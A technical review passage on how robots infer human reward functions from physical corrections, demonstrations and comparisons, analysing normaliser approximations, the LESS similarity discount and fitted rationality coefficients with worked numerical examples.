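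In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a model on more than a million trajectories from people, simulations and 21 kinds of robot to predict how far a task has progressed and which of two videos shows the task done better. Each comparison involves only two trajectories, so the method doesn't sum over possible trajectories, and no sample of alternatives can distort the comparison. Robots trained with the resulting rewards succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best competing method in each kind of test.

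Bobu is an author of *Masked IRL*, *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *ROBOMETER*, none of which uses LESS. These papers therefore provide no new test of the discount, but they address different problems, so the omission is not evidence against it.

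## Whether the discount carries over to physical corrections

The density of the observed movement cancels in Bayes' rule, so LESS affects a robot's inference only through the normaliser. Whether the discount matters for corrections therefore depends on how the robot computes the normaliser after a push. The robot has only milliseconds to seconds to do this, because Losey and colleagues want it to learn while the person is still interacting with the arm.

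### From a push to a preferred path

A push lasts a moment, but the reward depends on a whole trajectory. Losey and colleagues therefore estimate the path that the person would have preferred. Let ξᵣ be the robot's planned path, and let U list the torques that the person applies to the joints, which are zero except at the moment of the push. The preferred path is

ξₕ = ξᵣ + μ A⁻¹ U

The number μ sets how far the path moves, and the matrix A links each moment of the path to the moments before and after it. A push away from the laptop therefore bends the path smoothly and leaves its ends in place. Without these links, the path would jump sideways at the moment of the push and stay the same everywhere else.

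The likelihood is a Boltzmann model in which the person weighs the reward of the new path against the effort of pushing:

p(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) = exp(R(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²) / Z(θ)

Here λ sets how heavily effort is penalised, and the squared distance between the two paths is a proxy for that effort. The normaliser Z(θ) sums the same quantity over every path the person could have asked for.

### The online update

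To avoid computing that integral, Losey and colleagues approximate it around the planned path and keep only the value there, so Z(θ) becomes exp(R(ξᵣ)). The logarithm of the likelihood is then θ·[φ(ξₕ) − φ(ξᵣ)], minus an effort term that does not depend on θ. They add a bell-shaped prior with variance α around the current estimate θ̂. The most probable θ is where the slope is zero:

φ(ξₕ) − φ(ξᵣ) − (θ − θ̂)/α = 0

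This gives the update

θ_new = θ̂ + α[φ(ξₕ) − φ(ξᵣ)]

Suppose a push lowers the path's closeness to the laptop from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises its effort from 1.0 to 1.2. With α at 2, the weight on closeness falls by 1.0 and the weight on effort rises by 0.4. The robot avoids the laptop more but also penalizes long paths less, which the person may not have intended. Losey and colleagues therefore propose a second version that changes only the weight of the feature whose value changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of moments when the person had to push, from 5.24 to 3.56.

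The approximation is rough, because the planned path is the best one only for the robot's current estimate of θ. Suppose λ is 1 and there is one feature, which rises by 1 for each unit the path moves. The person pushes the path by half a unit. With the full normaliser, the likelihood is proportional to exp(θ/2 − θ²/4), which peaks at θ = 1, the weight for which half a unit is the ideal push. With the approximation, it is proportional to exp(θ/2), which grows without limit as θ increases, so only the prior limits the estimate of θ. In practice, the person also limits it by no longer pushing once the robot behaves well.

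The update still worked well in the tests. In a simple simulation where the person followed the assumed model, the update had a normalised regret (a measure of lost reward) of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a method that kept a full belief over two candidate values of θ. Ten people also corrected a real robot arm on three tasks. They spent less time and effort correcting the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it gave way and then returned to its old plan (p < 0.0001).

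Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues derive the same update for corrections and multiply the step by the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. They assume that the person first chooses the features of the new path and then chooses a push that produces them. Gentle pushes are more likely than wasteful ones with the same result, so a wasteful push suggests that the person wanted something the robot has no feature for. They estimate the rationality coefficient from the waste:

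β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that gives the same features, and k is the number of joints. With seven joints, λ at 1, and a squared size of 4 for the gentlest push, an actual push with a squared size of 5 gives a β̂ of 3.5. An actual push with a squared size of 11 gives a β̂ of 0.5, so the robot learns much less from it.

### What a single-path normaliser leaves out

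Adding the LESS discount to the update of Losey and colleagues would change nothing. With only the planned path in the normaliser, dividing each path's weight by its feature density D turns the likelihood into

exp(R(ξₕ) − R(ξᵣ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²) × D(ξᵣ) / D(ξₕ)

The two densities do not depend on θ, so they cancel when the robot compares candidate values of θ. The approximation has already removed every neighbour of the planned path from the normaliser, which also removes the crowding that LESS is meant to correct.

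Suppose the robot plans one of three identical paths to the right of the laptop, and the person pushes it onto the only path to the left. As before, people give a reward of 1 to paths on the side they prefer and 0 to the others. The push subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and switching between right paths subtracts nothing. If the normaliser includes all four paths, the odds that the person prefers the left are 5.12 under the Boltzmann model and 3.41 under LESS. If it includes only the planned path, the odds are 7.39 under both. The shortcut of including only the planned path therefore changes the odds more than the choice of model does.

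Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues come close to the reasoning behind LESS, because their model has the person choose features first and then a movement, the same order as in the attribute rule. If they had normalised over feature values, each value would have counted once, however many paths produced it. Their formula integrates over paths instead, which would count near-duplicates in full, but they then replace the integral with its value at the planned path. A discount could still change how far their update moves θ. The update compares how well a reward explains the push with how well random noise does, and if a designer discounted only the reward term, the ratio of densities would multiply that term. The robot would then put more trust in a push from a crowded region to a sparse one, but θ would move in the same direction.

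For demonstrations, the same paper sums over a sample of trajectories instead. LESS could therefore change what this robot learns from a demonstration without changing the direction of its learning from pushes.

### Sequences of pushes

Some preferences take several pushes to express. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong place. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the right place squeezes or stretches the bag, and the next one corrects this. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation infers that the person does not care about the bag.

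The paper gives a whole sequence of K pushes a single score:

V = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξₜ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

Here aₜ is the t-th push, ξₜ is the path after it, and γ is the penalty on effort. The factor α here discounts earlier pushes, so the paths after later pushes count more. The likelihood of the sequence is exp(V) divided by a normaliser, which the researchers approximate by the exponential of the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could reach under θ. They find these best sequences in advance by trying random moments for the pushes and optimising their forces, so the robot only looks up the result during the task.

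Nine people corrected the real arms in five episodes each, and the robot chose among three candidate rewards, so guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The robot identified the right reward in 82% of episodes when it scored the whole sequence of pushes, 31% when it treated each push as independent, and 53% when it compared only the final path with the original. In an online task with 15 people and simulated robots, comparing only the final path worked about as well as scoring the sequence with one robot but much worse with two. These gains come from linking the pushes and are not evidence about how to treat near-duplicates.

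Sequences create many more near-duplicates than single pushes do. Three pushes can fall on 20 moments in 1,140 ways, many of which lead to almost the same path. A full normaliser would count each of them, but the approximation counts only the best sequence, so its near-copies add nothing to the normaliser.

Unlike in the shortcut around the planned path, the best sequence here changes with θ, and its density can change too. A discount would therefore no longer cancel, but it would correct for crowding a second time. In the laptop example, using the best path for each preference gives odds of 4.48 that the person prefers the left. If the designer also divided each path's weight by its density before looking for the largest, the odds would fall to 1.49, because the discount would cut the weight of the best right path to a third. The two copies that justified this cut would already be gone from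 the normaliser. The full LESS answer is 3.41, so the shortcut is more accurate without the discount in this example.

Keeping only the best option can give different results from LESS, because it also ignores good alternatives that are clearly different from the best one. In the earlier example with clusters of 1, 10 and 1 trajectories, it gives odds of 2.72 for θ₁, compared with 1.99 under LESS, because it leaves out the middle cluster, which someone with θ₁ would have liked just as much.

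### Comparing a correction with generated paths

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid the large normaliser altogether. Their reward is a neural network that needs no features from the designer. The robot takes the part of the path that the person corrected, adds smooth random deformations to produce nearby alternatives, and trains the network to score the correction above each of them. It also trains the network to score the correction above the robot's original movement. Each comparison is a Boltzmann choice between two paths:

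P = exp R(ξₕ) / [exp R(ξₕ) + exp R(ξ′)]

The paths ξ′ are generated to be near-duplicates of the correction. LESS would leave each comparison unchanged, as it leaves any choice between two options unchanged, but the near-duplicates matter when the robot combines the comparisons.

Suppose closeness to the laptop is 1 for the original movement, 0 for the correction, and 0.1 for each of ten generated paths. A careful person gives closeness a weight of −3, and an indifferent person gives it 0. For LESS, the correction and the ten generated paths are fully similar to each other, and the original is similar to none of them. The table shows the odds that the person is careful, starting from even odds.

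| How the robot uses the paths | Odds of "careful" |
| --- | --- |
| Correction against the original only | 1.91 |
| One choice among all 12 paths, Boltzmann | 1.42 |
| One choice among all 12 paths, LESS | 2.46 |
| 11 separate comparisons, all counted in full | 7.63 |
| Comparison with the original, plus the average of the other ten | 2.19 |

In a single choice among all 12 paths, the near-copies weaken the evidence, because even a careful person would be almost as happy with any of them. LESS removes most of this effect. Separate comparisons instead make the robot too confident, because it counts ten almost identical comparisons as ten pieces of evidence when the person pushed only once.

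A useful discount here would make similar comparisons share their weight. Mehta and Losey's training formula already does this in effect, because it averages over the generated paths. However, they also describe using the number of comparisons to set how much each kind of feedback counts. If a designer then generates more alternatives for corrections than for demonstrations, corrections will have more influence, even though the person has given no more information.

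Fifteen people taught a real robot arm with this method, five on each of three tasks, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings each. The learned movements lost less reward than those of two competing methods on all three tasks, and less than those of a third, which imitates people's actions directly, on one task (p < 0.05). In simulations where the robot already had all the relevant features, methods that used those features did as well or better. The method can learn from few inputs, but none of the comparisons varied the number or similarity of the generated paths.

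None of these four papers on corrections tests a similarity discount, and the LESS experiments of Bobu, Scobee and colleagues did not include corrections.

### A rationality coefficient for each kind of feedback

Pushing a heavy arm, demonstrating a whole movement and choosing between two videos differ in difficulty, so people probably err more in some than in others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a robot should fit a separate β to each kind of feedback. They first told people which reward to pursue and chose the β that made those people's responses most likely. They then used that β to infer rewards that the robot did not know.

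Seven people took part in a study on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. For each of five rewards, they gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons. The demonstrations were deliberately hard: the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed no key. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The 2022 version of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports how the fitted coefficients compared with a default β of 1:

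| Feedback | Difference between fitted and default β |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Fitted better, p = 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference, p = 0.34 |
| Robot chooses which kind to request | Fitted better, p = 0.0001 |

The effect was largest when the robot chose what to ask for, because it then used β both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. Seven people is a small sample, but simulations gave similar results. When simulated people were both short-sighted and too focused on intense moments, the robot with the default β missed 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. It missed 11% with a fitted β and 5% with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events.

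Ghosal and colleagues also find that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They advise designers who are unsure of β to choose a low value.

They did not test physical corrections, but the same reasoning should apply to them. In the update of Losey and colleagues, including β multiplies the step by β:

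θ_new = θ̂ + αβ[φ(ξₕ) − φ(ξᵣ)]

Overestimating how carefully someone pushes therefore has the same effect as setting the learning rate α too high.

### Mistaking crowding for carefulness

A fitted β can also absorb the effect of near-duplicates. Suppose there is one left path and three identical right paths, and the researchers tell someone to value the left by 1 more than the right. The person follows LESS with a β of 1, so they go left 73% of the time. The Boltzmann model counts each right path separately, so it can match that rate only with a β of 2.10. If the researchers tell the same person to value the right by 1 more, the person goes right 73% of the time. The Boltzmann model predicts 75% even for someone choosing at random, so the best fit is a β of 0.

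The person is equally careful in both cases, but looks very careful when aiming for the sparse side and completely random when aiming for the crowded one. Fitting one β to equal amounts of both kinds of data gives about 1.29. The model then predicts that the person goes left 55% of the time when told to prefer the left, and right 92% of the time when told to prefer the right. The true figure is 73% in both cases, so no single coefficient can fix the model.

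The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose people count every path in full and have a β of 2.10, but a researcher assumes that β is 1. When told to prefer the left, people go left 73% of the time. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann model predicts 48% and LESS predicts 73%, so the researcher wrongly concludes that people discount near-duplicates. The online study by Bobu, Scobee and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it used a control group to measure the product of β and the difference in reward directly. It still assumes that people were equally careful in both groups.

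An example in the appendix to the 2022 version of the β study shows how large the confusion can be. A person can choose one option that strongly reveals their preference or any of several safer options that reveal less. Suppose that, under the person's true preference, the revealing option has a reward of 2, ten safe options have a reward of 1 each, and the opposite of each option has the negative of its reward. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model gives the revealing option a probability of 0.19. If the ten safe options are near-duplicates of one another, and so are their ten opposites, LESS gives it 0.70. The Boltzmann model would need a β of about 3.1 to match.

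Crowding can also distort inference when β is high. Ghosal and colleagues show that when several options tie for best, the likelihood of each approaches one divided by their number as β grows. If a demonstration ties with nine others under θ₁ but is the only best option under θ₂, the robot favours θ₂ by 10 to 1. If the ten tied options have identical features, LESS counts them as one, and the robot favours neither.

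Crowding could also explain part of a difference in β between kinds of feedback. On a ten-by-ten grid, 48,620 shortest paths connect opposite corners. With four tile colours, these paths have at most 1,140 combinations of colour counts, so on average more than 40 paths share each combination and earn the same reward. A demonstration is a choice among all these paths, while a comparison involves only two. If people treat paths with the same colours as one option, the β fitted to demonstrations will reflect this crowding as well as the difficulty of steering, while the β fitted to comparisons will not. A designer should therefore be wary of using a β fitted to demonstrations for pushes, because it may adjust for near-duplicates that the single-path normaliser already leaves out.
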